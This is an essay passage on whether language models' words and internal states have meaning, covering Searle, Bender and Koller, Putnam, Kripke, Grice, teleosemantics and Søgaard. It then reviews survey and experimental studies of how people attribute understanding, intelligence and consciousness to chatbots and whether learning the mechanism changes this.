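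Mixed mechanisms also make the chisel experiment harder to interpret. The model might produce the question about the father's lessons partly because it represents who owned the chisel, and partly because text that mentions a "late father" and a tool often leads to that question. If either influence is enough by itself, the model will still produce the question after researchers replace the father with a shopkeeper in its activations, even though it represented the owner and could have used that information. Researchers would have to suppress the shallow association before changing the owner.

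## What gives a model's words and internal states meaning

Suppose the experiment with the chisel's owner worked, and replacing the father with a shopkeeper in the model's activations changed its question as predicted. The researchers would have found a pattern of numbers that depended on the man's message and affected the reply. They would say that the pattern was about the man's father, but they would need a further argument to show that it was about a particular dead man, and not about the word "father", or about nothing.

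The content of a word or an internal state is what it is about. The reply "Did your father ever try to teach you?" raises three separate questions about content.

1. Does the sentence mean anything when a model outputs it?
2. Does the model mean anything by it?
3. Are any of the activations that produced it about anything?

Whether words have meaning and whether their producer has meaningful internal states can have different answers. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* contains meaningful sentences, but the photocopier means nothing by them. A man sitting in silence may have thoughts about his father. Even in ordinary conversation, what a word refers to can differ from what the speaker is talking about. In an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke, two people see Smith in the distance, take him for Jones and agree that Jones is raking the leaves. The name "Jones" still refers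 to Jones, though the man they are talking about is Smith.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that a system's internal states could have content even if the system had no mind, didn't understand language and wasn't conscious. So the man couldn't conclude that the model understood him just because some of its activations were about his father. But if none of them were about anything, it is hard to see what its understanding could have consisted of.

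### The Chinese room

*Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) gives the best-known argument that computation can't produce content. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines sitting in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in Chinese characters, and he looks up their shapes, follows the rules and passes other characters back. The rules are so good that Chinese speakers take his replies for those of a native speaker. He does everything that a computer would do if it followed these rules as its program, but he still doesn't understand Chinese. He concludes that running the program wouldn't be enough for a computer to understand Chinese either.

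Searle, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, gives the general argument behind the story.

1. A program is purely syntactic, which means that it specifies what to do with symbols by their form alone.
2. Minds have semantics, which means that their states are about things.
3. Syntax is not the same as semantics, and is not enough to produce it.
4. So running a program is not enough to have a mind.

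The sister's remark about matrices supports the first premise. The rulebook could consist of a language model's weights, and the man in the room would multiply and add. But the argument doesn't depend on matrices, and if it works, it works against every possible program. In *Is the brain's mind a computer program?*, Searle (1990) accepts that machines can think, since he regards the brain as a machine that thinks. He denies only that a machine can think just by running a program.

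Critics most often give the systems reply, which says that the man is only one part of the system, like the processor in a computer, so his ignorance of Chinese doesn't show that the whole system is ignorant of it. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. In an exchange in The New York Review of Books, Dennett quotes a letter in which Searle insists that the "bits of paper" add nothing to the powers of the man's brain. Dennett replies that critics claimed the whole system understands, not that it helps the man understand.

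Dennett is right about this, and memorising the rules helps Searle less than it seems to. The man can truthfully say in English that he understands no Chinese. But supporters of the systems reply never expected him to notice any understanding, so his report can't settle whether the system he runs has some. Like Leibniz's visitor to the mill, he might not be able to observe understanding from where he is, even if it is there.

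The story also leads readers to imagine a small program. If the man did one multiplication or addition per second, and a model with a trillion weights used each weight once per token, he would need more than 60,000 years to produce one token. Few people have reliable intuitions about such a process. In 1990 the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland illustrated this with a parody in which a man waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light can't be electromagnetic waves. He is producing such waves, but their frequency is far too low for anyone to see them.

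The parody targets the third premise, which Searle calls a simple logical truth and Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, calls an empirical claim. Each is right on one reading. Searle is right that the rules for handling a symbol don't logically entail what the symbol stands for. But this doesn't rule out that a system following such rules also has states with content, just as a description of moving molecules that never mentions temperature can be true of a hot gas. Whether a system has such states is an empirical question.

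Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, thinks the success of neural networks is evidence against Searle. This is a weak reply, because Searle granted from the start that the program's answers would be perfect. Havlík argues more convincingly that even a rule-follower has to identify each symbol and register its position among others, which he considers a minimal form of semantic content. Searle could accept this and reply that recognising a shape is still far from knowing that it means "chisel".

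Other critics proposed putting the computer in a robot with cameras and arms to connect its symbols to things in the world. Searle answers this robot reply by moving the room into the robot. Some of the characters now come from a camera and some of the man's replies move an arm, but he doesn't know that, and to him they are only more shapes. The same argument would also rule out understanding in brains, because a brain receives only nerve impulses, and its cells don't know which of them began in the eye.

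Searle also observes that people who give the robot reply have conceded his conclusion, because they think a program needs something besides its rules. He is right, but this makes his conclusion less useful to the sister. If a program could have content when it has the right connections to the world, she would have to show that a language model lacks them. The model that answered her brother had some connections to the world, since people wrote the text that shaped its weights, and her brother, a man with a chisel, had just written to it.

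### The octopus and the ants

In 2020 Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller argued that text doesn't provide the right connections. In their story, two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus, which has never seen anything on land, taps the cable. It learns to predict one islander's replies so well that it cuts the cable and answers in his place. This fools the other islander while the talk is routine. Then she writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to defend herself with only some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, so it can't help.

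Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate, which is usually about things outside language. The octopus in their thought experiment has only encountered the expressions, which they call form. They conclude that it can't learn meaning, and that a model trained only on form can't either.

The bear is the part of Bender and Koller's octopus story that matters least to their argument. A current chat model gives sensible advice about bears because its training text includes a great deal of advice from people who have met them. Bender and Koller could reply that the model, like the octopus, has learned only from text, though from much more of it. Good advice doesn't settle their question, which is what the model's words are connected to.

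In an earlier version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière answer with another thought experiment. A device records everything that people see, hear, feel and do, and a network learns to predict the next stretch of the recordings. This network would link the word "coconut" to the sight of a coconut and the effort of opening one. But it would have no more direct contact with coconuts than the octopus does, because it too learns only from signals that other creatures produce. They use the example to separate sensorimotor grounding, which links words to sensations and movements, from referential grounding, which links words to the things themselves. Cojocariu argues in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* (2026) that the problem of how a model's vectors could be about anything remains unsolved, but agrees that referential grounding is the kind that matters to it. A system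 could have a lot of sensorimotor grounding and still lack referential grounding, so a model's lack of senses doesn't show that its words fail to refer.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine a human in the octopus's position. Izzy has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber, and his only contact with the world is a screen that shows text and sends his messages. He gradually learns to use it and one day writes, "Get me out of here!" Most people would say that he had joined their linguistic community and that his words referred to things he had never met. Izzy's case shows that learning only from text needn't prevent reference. But he has a human brain and presumably wants to get out, so a sceptic can say that his words wouldn't refer without that brain and that desire.

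Marks can look like a picture or a sentence without meaning anything. In 1981 the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to resemble Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and hasn't drawn him. In Mandelkern and Linzen's version, ants at a picnic form the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" just as a friend named Luke, who is studying logic, texts the same sentence. Luke's claim is false, because Gödel proved it, but the ants haven't made a claim that could be true or false.

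Mandelkern and Linzen think Luke differs from the ants because he got Peano's name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano himself. Luke's knowledge of Peano can't be the difference. He had never heard of Peano until he read one false sentence about him, so his only real belief about Peano is wrong and fits Gödel better. Yet he managed to say something false about Peano. A language model's sentences also differ from the ants', because they look like English as a result of the model's training on English, not by accident.

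### History and surroundings

Kripke and Putnam made this kind of explanation, called externalism, prominent in the 1970s. In Kripke's simplified picture, somebody gives a thing a name, and the name then passes from speaker to speaker. Speakers can also rely on experts. Putnam said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms, because he used it for whatever the experts call elms.

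Putnam's Twin Earth is the most famous case. Twin Earth is just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is not H₂O but a different compound, XYZ. Before anyone knew any chemistry, a woman on Earth and her double on Twin Earth would have had the same beliefs about what they called "water". Her word referred to H₂O and her double's to XYZ, because those were the liquids around the people who had used the word. A brain scan, however detailed, couldn't show which liquid either of them was talking about. (Readers of the story have to overlook the fact that brains are mostly water.)

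Mandelkern and Linzen apply this to language models. They argue that the training text is more than bare form, because its words already have a history of use. This is their reply to the usual worry that models receive only form, which doesn't determine what a word refers to. If a model belongs to the linguistic community that produced the text, "Peano" in its output refers to Peano, even if nothing in the model identifies him. They think the question that matters is whether a model does belong to that community, and they leave it open.

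Suppose somebody on each planet trains a language model before chemists discover what "water" is made of. The two planets' texts are identical and both training programs start from the same random weights, so the finished models have the same weights too. If externalism is right, and a model's words take their reference from its training text, "water" refers to H₂O when one model outputs it and to XYZ when the other does. Someone with unlimited time to study both sets of weights couldn't tell which model came from which planet.

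The same thing can happen without a second planet. Suppose two strangers in different cities send a model the same message about a late father and a chisel, and the random draws used in sampling come out the same. The model computes the same activations and produces the same reply, "Did your father ever try to teach you?" But "your father" refers to a different man in each reply, even though the only difference between the two cases is who wrote to the model.

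If meaning depends on history and surroundings, nobody can establish or rule it out by inspecting the weights alone. A sceptic who looks inside and reports only numbers has learned nothing about what the words refer to, and an enthusiast who finds a feature for water has learned something about this only if he also knows where the training text came from.

Externalism makes it easy for words to refer, but Søgaard thinks it makes understanding too easy to attribute. He points out that a model could have the right causal relation to its training text and learn only that a capital letter often follows a full stop. This is a good objection to inferring understanding from causal history, but it doesn't apply to Mandelkern and Linzen, who argue only that a model's words may refer. It does limit how much their argument can help the man, since a model could produce words that refer to his father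 without having understood anything about him.

### Intentions

Kripke added that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she got it from. If she hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to her pet aardvark, she isn't referring to the emperor when she calls the animal. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a speaker may need some intention of this kind, but they say it would have to be undemanding, because small children refer to things without ever thinking about linguistic communities. They don't claim to know whether models have such an intention.

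Paul Grice's analysis of what a speaker means is more demanding. As Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, sets it out, a speaker means something by an utterance if she intends

1. that her audience form a certain belief or respond in a certain way,
2. that the audience recognise this intention, and
3. that their recognition of it be part of the reason why they respond.

Someone who shouts "Fire!" in a theatre usually has all three intentions, but someone who shouts it because of a tic has none of them, even if the audience runs for the doors. Grice's analysis concerns whether the model means anything by its question, and Leighton thinks that today's models plainly don't have such layered intentions. But he doubts that all language requires them. A two-year-old who points at a biscuit and says "want" is communicating, though she probably doesn't intend her mother to recognise her intentions.

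In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have literal meaning on a given occasion only if they are produced with the right intentions, and that language models can't have such intentions, so their sentences mean nothing.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin with ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and naturally takes her to be talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to agree that her statement was false, so her intention must have determined what "bat" meant. They argue more generally that any string of letters could belong to infinitely many possible languages, and that something about the speaker has to connect it to one of them.

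The intentions they require can be implicit. A speaker only needs an internal concept that corresponds to the word and explains why she says it. She doesn't have to think about the conventions of English. This makes their argument more reasonable, but it also makes the second premise depend on what goes on inside a model.

One of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's reasons for the second premise is that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether it refers to an animal or a piece of sports equipment. The vector is the same only in the input table, because attention then adjusts it to the context. Suppose researchers found a pattern of activations that occurs only when the model processes texts about the animal, and showed that this pattern makes the model write "bat". By Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account, the pattern would be a good candidate for an implicit intention. They could still deny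 that it was about animals, but they would need an argument that doesn't rely on the shared vector.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that a model's outputs aren't sensitive to meaning. They imagine a community whose language has the same sentences as English but with wildly different meanings, where a model trained on the community's texts would have the same weights as ours. But it is hard to change the meanings without changing the texts. People write that bats hang upside down in caves because bats do, and if "bat" meant "teapot", honest people would write something else. A philosopher can design a reinterpretation that keeps every sentence true, but it would also leave people's brains unchanged, and nobody takes that to show that people mean nothing by their words.

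Hattiangadi and Schoubye use what they call ersatz meaning to explain why chatbots are useful. Suppose a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and the model answers that a bat can. The user takes "bat" to refer to the animal because that makes the answer relevant and true. In effect, she pretends that a competent speaker wrote the answer, and she may learn something this way.

Others have compared a model to a photocopier and argued that its outputs inherit meaning from the training text, because training makes it produce text that people can understand. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies have meaning, but they reply to the argument about models with a dilemma. If understanding a text means only finding some interpretation that fits it, the argument shows only that the outputs have ersatz meaning. If it means finding the producer's interpretation, nobody can understand a model's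 output, because the model had none. The second half assumes that models lack intentions, so it can't persuade anyone who doubts this. Their conclusion also goes beyond their examples, such as "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." If a model output this and nothing in the conversation or the model settled who was wearing whose glasses, there might be no fact about what the second sentence meant, but it wouldn't follow that there was no fact about what "glasses" meant.

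### Training as selection

Kripke's theory concerns words in a public language. Other theories start with internal states. The simplest is that a state is about whatever it carries information about, as smoke carries information about fire. But almost everything carries information about something. Millière and Buckner imagine throwing block letters into a pond. With the right equipment, someone could work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent the word.

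Teleosemantics adds a requirement about function. Its proponents usually take a thing's function to be what natural selection, or a similar process, selected it for, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, because pumping is why hearts were selected. The philosopher Ruth Millikan and others used function to explain how internal states can be wrong. Certain cells in a toad's brain fire when something small moves past, and the toad snaps at it. If evolution kept those cells because they helped toads catch insects, a toad that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake, which it couldn't have done if the cells had no function.

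Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models can meet both requirements. Their internal states carry information about the world because the people who wrote the training text were writing about it. This connection is indirect, as is most people's connection to quarks and ancient cities. Training also selects some of these states because they carry that information. When developers reward a chat model for accurate answers, the reward depends partly on how the world is, so states that track the world are more likely to persist.

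This part of the argument depends on what the reward measures. Human raters can reward only answers they believe are accurate, so training might select a state for tracking what raters believe rather than what is true. If a model reliably repeated raters' common mistakes even though its training text contained the correct answers, that would be evidence that its states had the function of tracking raters' beliefs.

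Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that predicting text can sometimes be enough. Othello-GPT's record of the board helped it predict legal moves, so training may have given the record the function of tracking the board. *The Vector Grounding Problem* also concludes that a chatbot trained only on text can have referential grounding, while CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, lacks it because nothing in its training gave its states the function of representing the world accurately.

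Søgaard objects to theories on which only chatbots trained with human feedback can refer to things. Coelho Mollo and Millière's view fits this description only loosely, because of what they say about board games. Suppose a model is already so good that training with human feedback changes none of its weights. The files saved before and after that training are then identical. If the training is what gives a model's states content, only the second file has it. Søgaard finds it absurd that, when people copy both files across the internet, some of the copies would have content and others wouldn't.

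Defenders of historical theories have faced this objection before. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, assembles an exact copy of him. The copy walks to his house and seems to recognise his friends. Davidson held that it wouldn't mean anything by its words, because it had never learned them. For anyone who accepts this, Søgaard's case is no more absurd than a forged banknote that is physically identical to a real one. But whether a banknote is genuine depends on its history, whereas people who wonder whether a chatbot understood them expect the answer to depend at least partly on how it works. If two files will behave the same way in every conversation, it is hard to see why a user should care which one she has.

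For teleosemantics, circuits are part of the evidence. Researchers have to look inside a model to find which states carry information and affect the output, but they also have to know why training kept those states. The finished weights don't include that history, but researchers could learn something about it by saving copies of a model during training, as Nanda and colleagues did with the network that adds on clocks, and checking whether a state grew stronger as it became useful.

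### Role and structure inside the model

Some theories hold that the content of a system's states comes mainly from how they relate to one another. On an inferential theory, the meaning of a word or state depends on which inferences lead to it and which follow from it. Someone who knows what "elm" means can infer from "This is an elm" that it is a tree. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill used a theory of this sort in 2022 to argue that language models have captured important parts of meaning, even without reference.

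The theory works best for logical words. On this view, understanding "and" means being ready to infer "A and B" from A together with B, and to infer each of A and B from "A and B". A model that does this reliably would seem to mean "and" by "and". Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that an electrical circuit can follow the same pattern, with a lamp that lights only if both switches are on. The pattern expresses "and" only if A and B are already claims that can be true or false. This shows that a single word's role isn't enough to give it meaning. But an inferential theorist would look at the role of the whole vocabulary, which the circuit doesn't have.

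A finding about circuits is direct evidence here. When a model infers Texas from Dallas and Austin from Texas, and changing the middle step changes the answer, researchers have observed part of the inferential role of the model's state for Texas. If the model reached "Austin" only through an association with "Dallas", that part of the role would be missing.

Some philosophers, including Robert Brandom, think the role that gives words meaning lies in how speakers challenge, correct and rely on one another's claims, rather than inside the head. Leighton uses this tradition to argue that models already take part in linguistic practice, because they adjust when people correct them and others can draw conclusions from their output. He adds that models don't own their claims as people do, since nobody can hold a model responsible for what it said. One would check Leighton's conclusion by watching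 conversations. A circuit might help explain why a model accepts a correction, but it doesn't make the correction part of the practice.

Another group of theories relies on structure. A map represents a city partly because the distances on the map match the distances between the streets. *The Vector Grounding Problem* describes an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick showed GPT-3 some colour words with their numerical codes, such as 255, 0, 0 for red, and then asked it for the codes of new colour words. GPT-3 did well, which suggests that its colour words already stood in roughly the right relations to one another. In another study, researchers were able to use simple linear functions to map the internal spaces of 12 models trained only on text onto those of 14 models trained only on images.

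But structure is easy to find. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman pointed out that any collection with enough members can have any structure, if one is free to choose the relations. If we name each of 64 pebbles after a square on an Othello board, and call two pebbles neighbours when their squares touch, the heap has the structure of the board but doesn't represent it. Søgaard replies that researchers don't have this freedom with language models, because they fix the measure of distance between vectors in advance. He also cites evidence that models use these distances to draw inferences, and that models whose structure matches better tend to perform better.

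Søgaard's reply answers the objection about pebbles but not the one about Twin Earth. XYZ stands in the same everyday relations to rivers, thirst and rain as H₂O does, so a model's internal map would fit both planets equally well. Structure might narrow a state's content to the liquid people drink, but something outside the model would have to determine which liquid that is. Søgaard distinguishes weak reference, to other representations of the world such as images, from strong reference, to the world itself, and claims only that there is good evidence for the weak kind.

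### Interpretation and experience

Davidson and Dennett explained meaning and belief in terms of interpretation. For Davidson, we find out what a speaker means by finding the interpretation that makes best sense of what she says and does, assuming that she is mostly right and mostly reasonable. For Dennett, a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational agent with beliefs reliably predicts its behavior. On either view, it doesn't matter that a model can be described as matrix arithmetic, and its circuits matter only indirectly, for instance if studying them shows that an interpretation that has worked so far will soon fail.

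If a language model contradicts itself from one conversation to the next, an interpreter may not find a stable set of beliefs to attribute to it. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, therefore look at whether models behave consistently enough for goals to be the best explanation of what they do. They find the evidence from games suggestive but not decisive. They are much more confident that models have internal representations. They take five conditions from different theories of representation (carrying information, affecting behaviour, supporting reasoning, matching the structure of the world and arising from selection) and argue that language models meet all of them. This is a good strategy because it doesn't require knowing which theory is right.

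But it leaves out theories in which content comes from experience. Searle holds that the brain's causal features give thoughts the power to be about things, so a program that simulates the brain lacks that power, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet.

The appeal of this view is easier to see with a word like "sour" than with "Peano", which Luke used successfully without any experience of the man. People also have beliefs about their fathers while fast asleep. Searle answers that such beliefs have content because they could become conscious. If he is right, a circuit is evidence of content only when combined with a theory of which circuits are conscious. The matrix description would then matter only because it shows that the model is running a program.

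| Source of content | Is the matrix description relevant? | Would circuits be evidence? | What defenders conclude about models |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and community | No | Only of an intention to follow others' use | Words may well refer (Mandelkern and Linzen) |
| Speaker's intention | No | Yes, if intentions can be implicit | Outputs are meaningless (Hattiangadi and Schoubye) |
| Selected function | No | Partly, along with the training history | Some internal states refer (Coelho Mollo and Millière) |
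| Inferential role | No | Yes, unless the role is in public practice | Some meaning, perhaps without reference (Piantadosi and Hill) |
| Structure | No | Yes, if the model uses the structure | At least weak reference (Søgaard) |
| Interpretation | No | Only if they improve predictions | Open (Goldstein and Levinstein) |
| Consciousness | Only as a sign that the model is a program | Not without a theory of consciousness | A program alone has no content (Searle) |

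### Søgaard's five positions

Søgaard sorts the debate by what people think language models have. He finds five positions in the literature.

1. Models have syntax and no semantics (Searle, Bender and Koller).
2. They have inferential semantics, which concerns how pieces of text relate to one another, but their words don't refer (Piantadosi and Hill).
3. They also have reference, because their internal structure matches the world's (Søgaard's own earlier work).
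4. They have reference because they belong to chains of communication (Mandelkern and Linzen, Cappelen and Dever).
5. They have inferential semantics, but only chatbots trained with human feedback have reference (Patrick Butlin, Coelho Mollo and Millière).

He thinks the first two positions are closer than they look. A model is too small to memorise most of its training text, so it has to guess what comes next, and good guesses require inferences, such as that someone who bought a car bought a vehicle. People who insist this is only syntax may be using "syntax" more broadly. To get from the second position to the third, he points out that researchers have matched words in two languages without a dictionary, by comparing the shapes of two models' internal spaces. He doubts this would work if the models had learned only how words relate to other words within each language.

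Søgaard arrives at a sixth position, that a model's words get their reference from both internal structure and external history. Colour words may get their content mostly from structure, and proper names mostly from chains of communication. This is the most plausible of the six, because the theories that rely on a single source each fail on some ordinary words. Structure alone doesn't determine which man named James a name refers to. If history alone were enough, a model that had learned nothing about colour would grasp "red" as well as one that could place it between orange and purple.

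The question about the chisel contains words of both sorts. "Your father" would get its reference from the man's message, and inspecting the model could not reveal whose father that was. For "teach", by contrast, researchers could check the model's circuits for connections between its state for teaching and its states for a pupil, a skill and someone who already has the skill.

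## What users perceive, and whether learning the mechanism changes it

The sister wanted to change her brother's mind when she told him that the model was only multiplying matrices. Weizenbaum expected a plain explanation of how ELIZA worked to change people's minds in the same way. Psychologists can test whether people give up their impressions of a model when they learn how it works, which is a separate question from whether they should.

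### What people say about chatbots

A user can believe that a model understands what she tells it, is intelligent, or is conscious, and can believe any one of these without the others. The man with the chisel thought only that the model had grasped what he meant. Ordinary speech makes the three beliefs hard to separate. In the interviews behind CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, many people in the United States and India said that chatbots "know", "understand" or "think", apparently because they had no clear vocabulary for what the programs do. Someone who says "it understood me" may be making a claim about a mind or may only be using the closest word available.

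*Close encounters of the AI kind* (Rainie, 2025) reports that 49 per cent of Americans who use language models think the models are smarter than they themselves are.

The best-known figure on perceived consciousness comes from a survey of 300 US residents that Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming published in 2024. People rated ChatGPT from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100 ("clearly has conscious experiences"). The average rating was only about 26, though 67 per cent chose a number above 1. Live Science reported the survey under the headline *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*, but a person who answers 5 out of 100 hardly thinks that ChatGPT is conscious.

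Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 people the same question in the summer of 2024. This time 57 per cent chose a number above 1, so most people didn't quite rule out consciousness, but the average was 21.5 and the median was 6. The same people also rated ChatGPT's capacity for twenty particular mental states, which did not include understanding. They gave it an average of 59 for states related to intelligence, such as reasoning, memory and planning, but only 12 for states related to experience, such as happiness, fear and guilt.

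The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which runs regular surveys in about 70 countries, asked about understanding and consciousness in the same question. In 2025, 36.3 per cent of 1,023 people said that an AI had at some point truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious. Someone could have answered yes without wondering whether the model was conscious. Yet CIP's summary, *How the World Lives with AI*, states that one in three people believe their AI might be conscious, a figure that seems to come from this question. When CIP asked what had given people the impression, one of the answers was "She understood exactly what I meant", which is only about understanding.

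The project also asked which behaviours would be convincing signs of consciousness. Zarinah Agnew, its research director, reports that 58.3 per cent of people would find it somewhat or very convincing if an AI asked spontaneous questions that suggested genuine curiosity. (She says that learning and adapting over time scored highest, but gives a lower figure for it, 54.3 per cent.) Only 36.5 per cent said the same about statements of empathy. The question about the chisel is a good example of apparent curiosity, whereas "I understand how you feel" would have been a statement of empathy.

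People may be wrong about what sways them, though. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a survey where people judged passages of dialogue from language models. Emotional expression and reflection on the model's own thinking did more than apparent knowledge to make a model seem conscious, although the same cue raised some people's ratings and lowered others'. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* gives "I might be wrong" as an example of such reflection. Developers can train a model to write this phrase whether or not anything inside the model tracks how likely it is to be wrong.

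People also may not mean what they say. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* distinguishes ironic attributions, like a reader's sympathy for a character in a novel, from ones that people would sincerely endorse on reflection. Researchers can't easily separate the two with a questionnaire, especially since users may not know how seriously they take their AI companions. Actions that take effort or carry risk are better evidence of sincerity. Blake Lemoine, the engineer who thought that Google's LaMDA was conscious, sought a lawyer to represent LaMDA's interests.

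### The mechanism people already have in mind

An explanation replaces whatever someone believed before. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) discusses a survey of 2,301 American adults that the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research conducted in August 2025. Forty-five per cent thought that when a user asks a tool like ChatGPT something, it looks up an exact answer in a database, and 21 per cent thought that it follows a script of prewritten responses.

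So nearly half of them imagined something like Block's lookup machine, and another fifth imagined something like ELIZA. If a language model worked in either way, there would be good reason to deny that it understood anything. Someone who believes the model looks up its replies in a database might reasonably think more of it after learning that it composes each reply from probabilities that depend on everything written so far. An accurate lesson about the mechanism therefore need not lower people's opinion of a model.

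### Three videos about one technology

The fullest experiment on the subject, reported in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues, 2025), began in November 2024. The researchers randomly assigned 470 American adults with no special knowledge of AI to four groups. Three groups each watched a different video under five minutes long, and the fourth watched none. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired.

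The machine video explained that a model predicts the next word by giving every word in its vocabulary a probability. For example, a model might continue "My favorite summer activity is going to the..." with "beach", "waterpark" or "mountains". The tool video listed uses for language models and gave advice on writing prompts. The companion video compared talking to a model with talking to a close friend who truly cares, and ended by calling models "social and intelligent beings".

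People who watched the companion video gave models an average rating of 2.76, against 2.40 in the other groups. They gave higher ratings for cognitive capacities (5.00 against 4.47) and emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62), but not for bodily ones, which almost everybody rated close to 1. The difference remained when Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities the video mentioned, so viewers drew conclusions beyond the script. Still, the video told them outright that models understand people and show compassion, so the result partly measures how willing people are to believe a narrator.

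The machine video had no detectable effect on the ratings. People who watched no video averaged 2.44, while the machine and tool groups together averaged about 2.38, based on the published averages. The companion video made a difference about six times as large.

One possible reason is that the ratings for emotions were already so near the bottom of the scale that they could hardly fall. But the ratings for cognitive capacities were in the middle and could have fallen. The script's wording may explain why they didn't. The first stage of word prediction is called "context understanding". Viewers are asked how they would finish the sentence about summer, then told that they may have "paid attention" to words such as "favorite" and that attention in a language model "works similarly". A viewer could reasonably conclude that the model does much the same as she does.

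None of the videos in Chen and colleagues' study showed a matrix, a weight or a circuit. The study tested one friendly account of next-word prediction, which is very different from a sister saying "it's only multiplying matrices". The result is good evidence that a short lesson of this kind doesn't much change what people believe about a model's mind, but it doesn't show that the same is true of every mechanistic description, least of all one as detailed as Weizenbaum's explanation of ELIZA.

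People who watched any of the three videos were more confident in their ratings than people who watched none (4.95 against 4.47), although the average ratings were about the same. Those who watched the machine video also felt more positive about language models than people who watched nothing, and more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted. The explanation seems to have made people more comfortable with the technology, whereas Weizenbaum had expected a program to lose its appeal once it was explained.

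### Whether people follow the model's answers

Nine months later, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants, again including a group that watched no video. The companion video had the same effect on beliefs as before. This time, all participants also answered eight hard two-choice questions with help from "Theta", an invented language model whose replies the researchers had prepared using GPT-4o. Half of Theta's answers were wrong and, independently, half contradicted themselves. For example, one reply stated that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then mentioned a complete ban on diving there.

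Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75 per cent of the time, and the groups differed by only about two percentage points. The machine video made a difference when Theta contradicted itself.

| Agreement with Theta | Consistent replies | Self-contradictory replies | All replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewers of the machine video | 87% | 57% | 75% |
| All participants | 85% | 62% | 75% |

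The machine video didn't make people trust Theta less in general, but it made them react more strongly to a visible warning sign, self-contradiction. The researchers had arranged for the self-contradictory replies to be right as often as the others, so being more suspicious of them wouldn't by itself make people right more often. The main analysis didn't examine whether the video helped people notice wrong answers that read smoothly. People were generally poor at noticing wrong answers, agreeing with Theta 80 per cent of the time when it was wrong and 71 per cent when it was right. The difference was not statistically significant, and Chen and colleagues think it may reflect popular misconceptions about the topics.

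Working with Theta may have affected beliefs more than the machine video did. Among viewers of the companion video, those who had already answered the questions with Theta's help rated models' cognitive capacities at 5.41, compared with 5.83 for those who hadn't yet. Ratings were similarly lower among viewers of the tool video. The analysis was exploratory and found no clear drop across all four groups together, but it suggests that a few bad answers can lower people's opinion of a model more than a good explanation of how it works can.

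Colombatto and colleagues studied which beliefs are associated with taking a model's advice. Their 410 participants answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, and after each answer they saw what they took to be ChatGPT's choice. When it differed from their own, they switched 58 per cent of the time. Switching barely improved their accuracy, which rose from 62.7 to 63.1 per cent.

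People who thought ChatGPT more intelligent followed its advice more often. Those who credited it with more feelings followed it slightly less often. People who thought it more conscious were no more likely to follow its advice, and if anything slightly less likely (a correlation of −0.10), but they were more likely to say they trusted ChatGPT in general (0.25). A study that only asked people about their trust would therefore have been misleading about whether they follow its advice.

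These are correlations, so they don't show that believing a model is intelligent causes anyone to follow its advice. They also concern national populations. Colombatto and colleagues point out that a belief in the model's feelings may matter more when someone wants advice about relationships or mental health. If the man had asked the model whether to make up with a brother after a quarrel over the workshop, his belief that it understood him might have mattered a great deal.

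### The effect of words and of knowledge

In a 2024 study by Nanna Inie, Emily Bender and two co-authors, describing AI products in human-like language made people no more likely to trust them overall. Some of the 954 participants read descriptions of fictitious products in human-like language, and others read versions without it. What the product was for seemed to matter more than the wording. The study tested a worry, shared by many critics of the industry, that words such as "thinks" and "understands" lead people to trust software too much. Its result doesn't conflict with the effect of the companion video, since describing a system as one that "recognises" something is much milder than spending five minutes on how a model cares about its users. This study also measured trust, while the video study measured beliefs about minds.

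In 2025 Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel reported, from several studies, that people who score lower on tests of AI literacy tend to be more receptive to using AI. These people are more likely to find AI magical and to feel awe when it does something that seems to require a human being, but they don't think it is more capable or more ethical. Of all the evidence, this fits Weizenbaum's view best, because he expected a program to stop seeming magical once people knew how it worked. But people can be willing to use a system without believing that it understands. People who know more about AI also differ from others in many other ways, so a course on transformers might not make its students less receptive.

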